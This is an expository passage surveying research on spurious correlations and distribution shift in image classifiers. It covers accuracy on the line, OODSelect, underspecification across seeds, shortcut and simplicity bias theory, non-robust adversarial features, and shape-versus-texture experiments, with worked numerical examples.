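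Effective robustness does not measure overall quality. A model that scores 60% on the original test set and 50% on the new one is 3.6 points above the line, but it is less accurate than the other two models on both sets. Effective robustness also depends on which models the researchers used to fit the line. Models trained on the usual data rarely score far above it. The best-known model that does is CLIP, a network trained on captioned images from the web.

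### Whether the line means that spurious features are rare

Classifiers that are more accurate in-distribution are usually also more accurate on new distributions. If they gained their accuracy mainly by using spurious features, the more accurate ones should do worse when those features stop working. Many researchers therefore took the upward trend as evidence that harmful spurious features are uncommon in practice. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) found that carefully implemented ERM did as well as algorithms designed for new environments, which seemed to support this view.

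In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) dispute the inference and derive the conditions under which a shift can reveal that a classifier relies on spurious features. An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, describes one such condition: the correlation between the spurious feature and the label must reverse or become weak enough relative to the noise.

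A small change in the data is not enough to reverse the ranking of the two Waterbirds rules. In training, the background rule is right 95% of the time and the bird rule 90%. Suppose that in a new set of photographs, 92% of the birds appear on their usual background. The background rule then scores 92% and the bird rule still scores 90%. The background rule therefore has the higher accuracy both in distribution and out of distribution, even though its answers do not depend on the bird. The bird rule is more accurate only if fewer than 90% of the birds appear on their usual background.

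Salaudeen and colleagues find that accuracy on the line disappears when the conditions hold. A benchmark that shows the line is therefore misspecified as a test for spurious features, because classifiers that rely on them can still do well on it. The researchers audited widely used datasets and found the line in most of them. The datasets came from WILDS and from DomainBed, the collection that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz used, according to Stanford HAI's article on the work, *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025).

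The claim that spurious features are rare can mean two things. It may mean that classifiers seldom rely on them, but accuracy on the line provides little evidence for that. It may instead mean that relying on them seldom hurts accuracy under the shifts in these benchmarks, which the audit supports. The benchmarks are not a random sample of deployments, so they do not establish whether shifts in actual use are equally mild.

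Researchers can also build a test in which the correlation reverses. In Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, colour is strongly correlated with the label in both training and test images, but in opposite directions. *OoD Bench* (2022) distinguishes this kind of change, a correlation shift, from a diversity shift, in which new environments have features that were absent before.

*SpurAudio* (2026) tests methods that learn each class of sound from one or five labelled recordings. Accuracy fell when the test broke the correlation between sounds and their background noise, and fell further when more test recordings had a background that matched the examples of a different class.

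Spurious correlations can also make accuracy on new data harder to predict. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current prediction methods failed on datasets where the label was strongly correlated with another attribute. When the researchers tested one class at a time, which removes that correlation, the methods worked again, and their average rank correlation with the true accuracies was between 0.64 and 0.79, depending on the class.

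Salaudeen and colleagues recommend giving priority to benchmarks without accuracy on the line. But the absence of a line does not prove that spurious features are responsible. The scattered results on tissue slides, for example, could have several causes, including differences between training runs. Benchmarks in which correlations reverse would also exaggerate the danger if such reversals are rare in practice.

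### Selecting the images on which better models do worse

An average over all the new data can hide a group for which accuracy falls. Suppose a hospital replaces a classifier with one that has higher in-distribution accuracy, and that its new patients belong to two groups:

| | Share of new cases | Old classifier | New classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Smaller group | 30% | 60% | 45% |
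| All new cases | 100% | 74% | 76.5% |

Overall accuracy rises, as expected from accuracy on the line, but predictions become less accurate for nearly a third of the patients. A developer who knew the groups could report worst-group accuracy, which falls from 60% to 45%, but most datasets do not record the relevant groups.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect that searches for such images without group labels. It has four steps:

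1. Train many classifiers on the same data and measure the in-distribution accuracy of each.
2. Run every classifier on every out-of-distribution image and record whether it was right.
3. Choose a subset size S, then look for S images on which average accuracy has the most negative correlation with in-distribution accuracy across the classifiers.
4. Recalculate the correlation for classifiers that played no part in the search.

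There are far too many subsets to try them all, so the search gives each image j a weight sⱼ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights gradually to minimise

correlation + λ (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

The second term keeps the total weight close to S. The researchers used 60% of the classifiers for the search, 20% to choose its settings and 20% for the final result.

One study trained 1,800 classifiers on four collections of chest X-rays to decide whether an image shows any abnormality, then tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth collection. Across the classifiers, the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy was 0.86 on the full test set, but −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000 images (77% of the total).

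They compared the selected images with random subsets and with the images that the classifiers most often got wrong. Their detailed results, from a separate calculation, put the correlation at 55,000 images at −0.46 instead of −0.60:

| Images in subset | OODSelect | Random | Most misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 55,000 | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
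| 65,000 | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 71,433 (all) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

The random subsets show that taking fewer images does not by itself reverse the correlation. The most-misclassified subsets test whether OODSelect merely finds hard images. Difficulty may explain a little of the effect in the smaller subsets, where the lowest correlation for this control was −0.44, but it cannot explain the effect in subsets of 30,000 images or more. The reversal also persisted when the search and the final check used different families of networks.

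In other datasets, the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below contained about half of the online comments, a quarter of the photographs from a new camera trap and only 6% of the sketches. The camera-trap subset included partly hidden bobcats and infrared shots, while the images left out tended to show centred animals in daylight, like the training photographs.

### What a selected subset can prove

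OODSelect looks for a negative correlation, so finding one among the classifiers used in the search proves very little. The hospital example shows how easily selection can reverse a trend. Out of 1,000 new cases, the new classifier gets 70 more right than the old one in the larger group and 45 fewer in the smaller group. Suppose it corrects 70 of the old classifier's mistakes in the larger group and makes no new ones there. Leaving out those 70 cases produces a subset of 930 on which accuracy falls from 79.6% with the old classifier to 74.7% with the new one. The subset contains 93% of the original cases, but the group that does worse makes up only 30% of them. Similarly, better classifiers don't do worse on every one of the 55,000 X-rays, many of which may be images on which all the classifiers perform about equally well.

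The trend also reversed on the selected images for classifiers held out of the search, which is stronger evidence that the reversal was not due to chance. It suggests that the more accurate classifiers share a weakness on at least some of these images. Because the researchers held out classifiers but not images, the result does not show that the next 55,000 X-rays from the same hospital would contain a similar subset.

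A correlation also measures how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. At a correlation of −0.99, the best classifiers could lose 20 points on the subset or only half a point, so readers need the accuracies themselves to judge the harm.

A negative correlation also does not identify its cause, since both spurious features and labelling errors would produce one. When an X-ray has the wrong label, a better classifier is more likely to give the correct answer, which is then counted as a mistake. The most-misclassified control helps to rule out errors that mislead nearly every classifier, but not those that mainly affect the best ones. A difference in how two hospitals define an abnormality would have a similar effect to labelling errors.

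Salaudeen and colleagues looked for a medical explanation in the patients' records. A category of conditions affecting the lining of the lungs had a prevalence of 68% in the selected subset, compared with 61% in the full set. The difference is statistically significant but too small to define the subset. Images without any finding made up 39% of the subset and 38% of the full set, so a different mix of the two classes does not explain the reversal.

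Salaudeen and colleagues acknowledge an opposing view, that a correlation which still helps on the new data as a whole should not count as spurious. That view is reasonable for a developer who cares only about average accuracy, but less so for the hospital in the example, where the new classifier misses more cases in one group of patients. In their NeurIPS abstract, they write that accuracy on the line "can be" a product of aggregation, while another version of the paper has "often". "Can be" fits the evidence better. A stronger test would select the subset from half of the images, identify what those images have in common, and check whether images in the other half with the same property also show the reversal.

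## Why training favours some features over others

In the Waterbirds example, ERM selected the background rule because it had the lower training loss. Often, though, competing rules have the same training loss. Suppose that every water bird in the training set appears on water, every land bird appears on land, and all the birds are easy to see. The background rule and the bird rule then both correctly classify every training image and every held-out image from the same source. They would classify a gull in a forest differently, but neither set contains such an image. Which rule the network learns depends on its design and on the details of training.

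### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many classifiers with about the same in-distribution accuracy. These classifiers can behave differently on new data. They distinguish this from the original Waterbirds problem, where the most accurate rule for the training distribution has to use the spurious feature. In that case, repeating the training should produce the same defect each time.

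To look for such differences, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random seed, the number that controls random choices in training such as the starting parameters.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across copies |
|---|---|---|
| Original test set | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Heavily pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Very low contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
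| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet (familiar objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

Accuracy on the original test set barely predicted which copies would do better on the damaged images. The spread between copies was large for pixelation but small for ObjectNet, so the seed matters much more for some shifts than others. Average accuracy can also hide differences between copies. Two copies disagreed on 50.9% of ObjectNet images, compared with 24.5% of original test images from the same classes. Part of that increase is unavoidable, because networks that make more errors have more chances to make different ones.

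The seed can also change which shortcut a model uses. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of a language model to rate how similar two sentences are. All scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the standard test. They also measured how strongly each version associated occupations with women. The correlation between those associations and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions.

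Recent models have the same problem. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model six times with different seeds. The error rates differed by only 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings from the training source, but by 8.57 points on another collection. The version with the lowest error on the first set had the highest on the second. All six runs began with identical parameters, so even the order of the training examples may be enough to cause such differences. (The task is transcription, not classification.)

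Developers could train many copies of a model and keep the one that does best on a shifted test set, but its advantage may be luck. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) compares networks by how often a proof can guarantee that a tiny change to the input won't alter the answer. On one dataset, the correlation between the networks' results on two test sets was as low as 0.31. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that researchers in medical imaging need stronger evidence before they call one model better than another, since copies of the same model trained with different seeds can differ significantly.

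### Predictivity and availability

Chance explains why copies of one network differ, but networks also favour some of the same features. Many image classifiers, for example, rely more on texture than on shape. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) explains such preferences with two properties of a feature. Its predictivity is the share of examples in which the feature alone gives the right label. Its availability is how easily a network can extract it from the input. In the Waterbirds training set, the background has a predictivity of 95%, and it fills most of the image.

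Hermann and colleagues built artificial datasets in which they could set the two properties separately. Each example has a core feature z_c and a shortcut feature z_s, both numbers whose sign points to one of two classes. The sign of the core feature is right 90% of the time. The input is a list of 100 numbers that combines the two features:

x = α_c z_c w_c + α_s z_s w_s

Here w_c and w_s are fixed random directions, and α_c and α_s set how strongly each feature appears in the input. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available but adds no information about the label, just as recording heights in millimetres instead of metres adds no information, so an optimal classifier would give the same answers before and after the change.

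The researchers scored each network on a scale from −1 (follows only the core feature) to +1 (follows only the shortcut). They defined shortcut bias as this score minus the score of the optimal classifier. When both features were 90% predictive, networks favoured the one with the larger α. They also favoured a less predictive shortcut when α_s was large enough, and one network had a bias of 0.53. When the shortcut was 85% predictive and 64 times as strong in the input as the core feature, the bias increased with the number of layers. Linear networks, which only scale and add their inputs, showed little bias, but a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it.

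They also derived the direction of the preference for very wide two-layer networks, using an approximation called the neural tangent kernel that makes training easier to analyse. In a linear network, neither feature has an advantage, whatever their strengths. A network of ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input, is more sensitive to the feature with the larger value of

α × Φ⁻¹(predictivity)

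The probits of 90% and 85% are 1.28 and 1.04, so a shortcut that is 85% predictive has the advantage once α_s is about 24% larger than α_c. The formula does not give the size of the bias, and its derivation relies on several further approximations, so it is weaker than the paper's broader claim that shortcut bias is inevitable in nonlinear networks.

The same preference appeared in images. A ResNet-18 learned to classify pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. When the circle was larger, the network favoured its colour, even if that colour was less predictive. In another experiment, the researchers held the bird's predictivity at 99% in Waterbirds and raised the background's. Accuracy on birds with the unusual background fell much further than it would have for an optimal classifier. It rose again when they enlarged the birds or removed patches or colour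 from the background.

Changing the background directly is important because explanations based on availability can easily become circular, with a feature counted as available just because a network relies on it too much. There is also no agreed measure of availability. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) lists several rival accounts of what makes a feature simple, and therefore available. On one account, a feature is simple if a linear probe (a linear classifier trained on a network's internal activations) can detect it before the network is trained.

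The training algorithm also affects which features a classifier learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method of adjusting parameters in small steps, with a newer method called Muon on images of digits with one added spurious pixel. When the pixel was faint, SGD did better because it concentrated on the digit, which was then the dominant feature. When the pixel was bright, SGD concentrated on the pixel, and Muon did better because it learned both features at the same time.

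### When a simple feature overrides a complex one

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple rules over complex ones. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an extreme case from a 2020 experiment by Shah and colleagues. In one class, each image had a handwritten 0 in one half and a photograph of a car in the other. The second class had a handwritten 1 and a truck. Either half was enough to determine the label, but every network the researchers trained used only the digit. Replacing the vehicle did not change their answers, and larger networks behaved the same way. The 2026 work reports a method that leads networks to use the vehicles.

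Networks can use a complex feature when a simpler one leaves some uncertainty about the label. In *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks*, Du (2023) trained a network on images that paired the digit 1 with photographs of automobiles or cats, and another digit with photographs of trucks or dogs. The label was always the object in the photograph, so the photograph alone determined it, while the digit only narrowed it to two options. Du then tested the network on every combination of digit and photograph. When the digit was 1, the network labelled 99.7% of the images as automobiles or cats, and it labelled 99% of the dogs as cats. It had learned to recognise animals and vehicles, but it mainly used this to choose between the two labels that went with the digit.

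### What a network learns first

One explanation for this pattern is the order in which networks learn features. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, work first published in 2023, analysed the first steps of training, when a two-layer network behaves almost like a linear model. In their set-up, each input is the sum of a core feature v_c, a spurious feature v_s and noise. Each feature's contribution to the output grows at a rate proportional to its squared size in the input multiplied by a fraction:

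- core feature: ‖v_c‖² × n_c / n
- spurious feature: ‖v_s‖² × (n_same − n_other) / n

Of the n training examples, n_c belong to the class in question. The spurious feature appears in n_same examples of that class and n_other examples of the other class.

For example, suppose that 500 of 1,000 images show water birds, and that 475 water birds and 25 land birds appear on water. The fraction is 0.50 for the bird and 0.45 for the background, so the bird contributes slightly more if the two features are the same size. If the background feature is twice as large, its rate is 4 × 0.45 = 1.8 times the squared size of the bird feature, compared with 0.50 times for the bird, and the background quickly dominates the output.

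Slightly later in training, the noise in each feature starts to matter. Let R_c and R_s be the noise in the core and spurious features, each divided by the feature's size. If the classes are balanced and few examples lack the usual spurious feature, the core feature contributes at most about √2 × R_s / R_c to the network's output on a typical example. When R_s is one-twentieth of R_c, this limit is about 0.07, while the target output is 1. The result applies to a particular point early in training, so the network might still learn the core feature later.

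Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that the imbalance can last until the end of training. They analysed linear networks on data that form clusters, most of which contain the shortcut. If the cluster centres lie in perpendicular directions, each at distance 1 from the origin, the final weight on a cluster's direction is

share of the data / (variance within clusters + share of the data)

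When the variance within each cluster is 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.47 and one with 5% gets 0.09. When the variance is 0.001, both weights are close to 1. The large clusters dominate because the examples within each cluster vary. This is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks show little bias, since they measured bias as departure from the optimal classifier. The weights here minimise the squared error for a linear model, so the preference comes from the data.

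### A proof that a shortcut can suppress the signal

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, June 2026) proves how a nonlinear network learns a shortcut in one simple task. Each input is a list of d numbers, all +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule called exclusive-or (XOR). Neither number alone gives any information about the label. The third number is the shortcut, a spurious feature that equals the label except in a small share λ of the examples. The remaining numbers are random. XOR is always right, but it requires combining two numbers, while the shortcut requires only one.

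At the start, the network's outputs are close to zero and every example has about the same influence on the parameters. The parameters for both the signal (XOR) and the spurious feature grow by a roughly constant factor per step. The spurious feature also receives a direct push at each step because the third number alone correlates with the label. The corresponding push for the signal is smaller by a factor of about √d, so the spurious feature soon dominates.

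The spurious feature then suppresses the signal by reducing the loss on most examples. An example's influence on training is 1/(1 + e^γ), where γ is its margin, or how strongly the output favours the correct label. At a margin of 5, this influence is below 1%. Once the shortcut has given nearly all the examples a large margin, those examples do little to change the network. The examples where the shortcut is wrong still have a strong influence, but there are too few of them for the network to learn XOR.

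As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on examples where the shortcut predicts the correct label and 0% on the exceptions, even with about as much training data as the network would need to learn XOR if the shortcut were absent.

The theorem requires the fraction of exceptions, λ, to become much smaller than 1/log d as d grows, so exceptions almost disappear. If λ stays constant, the influences of ordinary examples and exceptions on the spurious feature eventually balance, at a margin of ln((1 − λ)/λ). With 10% exceptions, that margin is 2.2. Each ordinary example then has an influence of 0.1 and each exception 0.9, so the totals are equal (90% × 0.1 and 10% × 0.9). If the spurious feature grows past this point, it starts to shrink, which allows the signal to grow.

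LaBonte and Muthukumar tested this in simulations with d = 100. When exceptions were common enough, several units of the network learned XOR after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. They haven't proved this for a whole network. In their simplified model of a single unit, the signal grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) ln((1 − λ)/λ), where λ is the fraction of exceptions. The rate is 0.40 with 10% exceptions and 0.09 with 1%. In that model, rarer exceptions delay learning of the core feature but don't prevent it.

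### How the amount of data changes the preference

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, looked at how the preferred feature depends on the number of training examples, N. They treat learning as a way of compressing the labels. Suppose that a sender wants to transmit the labels to someone who already has the inputs. The sender can first describe a prediction rule and then transmit whatever extra information is needed to recover the labels. Leaving out a part that is the same for every rule, the cost is

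cost = bits to describe the rule + N × excess bits per example

The excess is how many more bits each label takes, on average, than it would with the true probabilities. A complex rule takes more bits to describe but can save bits on every example.

The following example uses invented numbers to compare three rules. The all-features rule infers an example's environment and then also uses correlations that hold only in that environment, so it can fail in a new one.

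| Rule | Bits to describe | Excess bits per example | Cost, N = 1,000 | Cost, N = 20,000 | Cost, N = 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 100 | 0.20 | 300 | 4,100 | 40,100 |
| Robust rule | 1,100 | 0.05 | 1,150 | 2,100 | 11,100 |
| All-features rule | 5,100 | 0.01 | 5,110 | 5,300 | 7,100 |

The robust rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe than the shortcut but saves 0.15 bits per example, so it uses fewer bits in total after about 6,700 examples. The all-features rule takes another 4,000 bits to describe and saves a further 0.04 bits per example, so it uses the fewest bits in total after 100,000 examples. If networks choose the rule with the lowest total, adding data improves accuracy in new environments when they switch to the robust rule and can reduce it when they switch to the all-features rule.

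The range in which the robust rule needs the fewest bits in total doesn't always exist. If the all-features rule took only 1,300 bits, there would be no such range. If the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut, the robust rule saves no bits per example, so more data of the same kind will never favour it.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on altered images of handwritten digits, which had to be classified as below or above 5. They coloured the digits so that colour was a simple but unreliable clue, and added small watermarks whose patterns depended on the environment. Using the watermarks required memorising many patterns. To estimate how many bits each rule takes to describe, they trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative, then added up the excess loss on new examples until it levelled off. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn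 it from few examples.

They then trained new networks on datasets of different sizes with competing features. To find out which feature a network relied on, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and measured how much accuracy fell. In one set of experiments, networks switched from colour to digit shape as the dataset grew, and they switched earlier when colour was a less reliable clue. In the other set, networks relied on digit shape at intermediate dataset sizes and later switched to the watermarks. They made this switch later when there were more watermark patterns. Across all experiments, the correlation between the predicted and observed switching points was 0.976.

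This is strong evidence for the theory in a setting designed to fit it, where each candidate rule uses a separate feature. Even in this setting, networks changed over gradually instead of switching at a single point. The theory also takes as given how quickly a network learns each feature alone, so it predicts which feature the network will use but doesn't explain why some are easier to learn. It doesn't give developers a practical reason to collect less data, since they would first need to know which features are robust. The calculation assumes that extra examples come from the same mix of environments. Examples from more varied environments can make the shortcut less predictive, which favours the robust rule sooner.

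### Adversarial examples and non-robust features

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often too little for people to notice, so that a classifier misclassifies it. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that these errors, which researchers had often regarded as meaningless flaws in networks, come from tiny patterns in images that people can't see but that do predict the label. ERM uses any predictive feature, so networks learn these patterns, and an attacker can change them.

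In one definition, a feature f is a number calculated from the input x, and the label y is +1 or −1. The feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive. A useful feature is non-robust if that average becomes negative when an attacker makes the worst allowed small change to each input.

They tested the argument by training networks on images with apparently wrong labels:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
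2. Change the pixels slightly until an ordinary network classifies the image as a cat. People still see a dog.
3. Label the image "cat".
4. Train a new network only on images altered in this way, then test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
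| Altered images, same new class for every image of a class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. In the last row's experiment, if all the training dogs were labelled "cat", a network that learned from their visible shape would call the dogs in the test set cats. To do well, the network had to learn from the tiny changes, so those changes must contain patterns that also predict the labels of ordinary images.

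In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that kept mostly the features used by a network that had undergone adversarial training, which trains on the worst small change to each input. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with some resistance to attack, which suggests that the vulnerability comes partly from the data.

Later replies limited the argument without overturning it. Gabriel Goh found that visible features could explain a small part of the accuracy when the new classes were random. That objection does not apply to the last row, where visible features point to the wrong class. Preetum Nakkiran created adversarial examples from which a new network could not learn to classify ordinary images, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that not every attack uses predictive features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial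 bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular network. Some adversarial images may also mean more to people than the original argument implies. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments in which people guessed, well above chance, which labels a computer would give to most of the images.

Non-robust features are not necessarily spurious. Ilyas and colleagues tested their networks on images from the original distribution, so the results do not show whether the tiny patterns would still be predictive in images from a different camera or place. A feature can also be robust to small changes and still be spurious. No invisible change to the pixels turns a lake into a forest, so adversarial training should do little to reduce a network's reliance on the background in Waterbirds. In the experiment with digits and vehicles, adversarially trained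 networks still did not use the vehicles. Resistance to tiny changes should therefore help with a natural shift only if the shift disrupts the same fragile features.

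## Testing which features matter by changing the input

A classifier's accuracy does not show which features it uses. Researchers can find out by changing one feature of an input and checking whether the output changes. Shah and colleagues did this by replacing the vehicle beside a handwritten digit.

### What sensitivity means

A classifier is sensitive to a feature if its output changes when only that feature changes. Researchers measure this by making such changes to inputs, which are called counterfactual edits. If an edit changes a core feature and therefore the correct label, such as replacing a gull with a sparrow, the output should change. If it changes only a feature that should not matter, the output should stay the same. A good classifier has to pass both kinds of test, because one that labels every image a water bird would pass every test of the second kind.

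The tester must first decide which features should matter, which is not always obvious. *Noise or Signal* (Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues, 2020) sorted ImageNet photographs into nine broad classes and trained networks on versions with the object removed. The networks still classified around 40–50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) painted the objects out of photographs and tested ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which choose among 1,000 classes, on the remaining backgrounds. Six representative models averaged 13.3% accuracy.

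A background can be useful evidence of what an object is. If a photograph shows a blurred bird far out at sea, "gull" is a better guess than "sparrow". A test can measure how strongly a classifier responds to the background, but whether that response is a fault depends on the intended use.

### Crossing birds with backgrounds

A crossed test uses every combination of two features. Suppose a classifier of water birds and land birds has these accuracies:

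| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Water bird | 98% | 60% |
| Land bird | 62% | 97% |

Average accuracy is 97.5% where bird and background agree and 61% where they conflict, a drop of 36.5 points. On an ordinary test set in which 95% of the birds have their usual background, accuracy would be 95.7%, and the problem would be easy to miss. These figures are invented, but the lower ones are close to the worst-group accuracy that Sagawa and colleagues measured on Waterbirds.

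The same table shows that the classifier uses both the bird and the background but responds more to the bird. It labels 98% of water birds on water and 60% of water birds on land as "water bird". For land birds, the figures are 38% on water and 3% on land. Switching the background from land to water raises the share of "water bird" answers by 38 percentage points for water birds and 35 for land birds. Switching the bird from land bird to water bird raises it by 60 points on water and 57 on land.

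Pasting an object onto a new background changes the image in other ways, for example by leaving unnatural edges. Xiao and colleagues controlled for this by comparing two sets of pasted images, one with backgrounds from other photographs of the same class and one with backgrounds from random classes. One network scored 96.2% on the original photographs, 82.3% with same-class backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. The class of the background therefore accounts for only 6 points of the 19.9-point drop between the originals and the images with random backgrounds.

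Across networks trained on the full ImageNet collection, this gap was 6–14 points. More accurate networks tended to be better at classifying backgrounds alone, but also to lose less accuracy when the background was misleading, so a network can use the background and still recognise the object. The gap is an average, however, and for 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues could find some background that made the classifier give the background's class instead.

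Bersch and colleagues varied how strongly the background mismatched the object. They ranked classes by how similarly ten trained networks represent them, so that other birds are close to a hen, and pasted objects onto backgrounds from classes at different distances in this ranking. Accuracy fell by about 9–19 points from the closest pairs to the most distant. It trended downward with distance in all 35 models they tested, even after they accounted for the object's size and position and for visible edges. However, distances taken from a hierarchy of word meanings gave differently shaped curves, so the smooth decline applies to visual similarity as measured by classifiers, not to every notion of an unusual background.

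### Shape against texture

A bird can easily be cut out of its background, but shape and texture are harder to separate because they belong to the same object. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional neural networks (CNNs), a common kind of image network that applies the same small filters across the whole picture, on images whose shape and texture conflict. They made these images with style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. One image has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

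The researchers made 1,280 such images from 16 categories, using only source images that all four of their networks classified correctly. They showed the images to people for 300 milliseconds each and gave the same images to the networks. They then counted the answers that matched either the shape or the texture and calculated

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture in an image, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time and ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time. The other three networks also favoured texture. Training a ResNet-50 on images repainted in the styles of random paintings raised its rate of shape answers to 81%, so the network's design does not make a preference for texture unavoidable.

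In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raised three objections to the experiment. The transferred texture often also included colours and pieces of outline. It covered the whole image, while the shape occupied only part of it. Finally, people answered by clicking on icons that showed the outlines of objects, which may have steered them towards shape. The first two issues could exaggerate the networks' preference for texture, and the third could exaggerate the human preference for shape.

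In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) also found problems with the score. A network that recognises the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has the same shape bias as one that recognises them in 80% and 20%. Many of the images are hard to recognise, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged. With all their usual classes available, the networks' top answer matched the shape in only 4% of cases on average and the texture in 21%. When Kim and colleagues restricted the choice to a few classes, as the original test does, the figures rose to 20% and 30%. For the same images, these averages give a shape bias of 16% with all the classes and 40% with the restricted set.

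Kim and colleagues built a replacement image set with ten categories that people recognise mainly by shape, such as hourglasses, and ten that they recognise mainly by texture, such as brain coral. They show each cue (visual feature) in as pure a form as possible and record how high the correct class ranks among all the network's answers. The texture share of ResNet-50's score was 0.49 on this test, compared with 0.77 on the older images. The new images are clearer, but the new test measures how well a network recognises each cue by itself, whereas the original experiment measures which cue determines the answer when both are present.

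### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one feature of ordinary photographs at a time, rather than setting features against each other, and measured the share of its original accuracy that each classifier kept. To disrupt global shape, they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 × 6 grid also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. A filter that smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges weakened texture, and conversion to greyscale removed colour. Twenty people took the same test, this time choosing from written names instead of icons.

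| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without much of the texture but only 28% without local shape. Burgert and colleagues concluded that such networks rely mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. Better training more than doubled the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept without local shape. Weakening the texture lowered accuracy much more in networks trained on satellite images than in those trained on ordinary photographs. Most of the medical classifiers depended heavily on colour.

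These results do not directly contradict those of Geirhos and colleagues, because preferring a feature when cues conflict is different from relying on it in ordinary use. A network could follow texture whenever it is visible and otherwise recognise objects equally well by shape. It would choose texture in every conflict, yet lose no accuracy when texture disappeared. The first result would matter in a new environment where misleading textures were common, and the second in one where images were blurred. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses both kinds of test on its own networks, and so describes a shift of preference towards shape without claiming that the networks strictly rely less on texture.

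Losses from two kinds of suppression are also hard to compare, because one operation may remove more of its target feature than the other. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, a filter like theirs leaves about 52% of the texture signal, while the 6 × 6 shuffle leaves about 18% of the shape signal. These percentages are not on a common scale either. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, point out that moving a photograph five pixels sideways sharply lowers the shape measures without making the object harder to recognise.

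They proposed a scale based on how well the categories can still be told apart. They describe every image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculate J, the spread between the categories divided by the spread within them. The damage from an operation is then

SDI = 1 − J_suppressed / J_clean

An SDI (semantic degradation index) of 0 means that the categories are as distinct as in the clean images, and 0.5 means that the ratio has halved. Jiang and colleagues blurred images to weaken texture and warped them to distort shape, each at many strengths. At equal SDI, all five CNNs lost more accuracy from blur than from warping. This suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues concluded.

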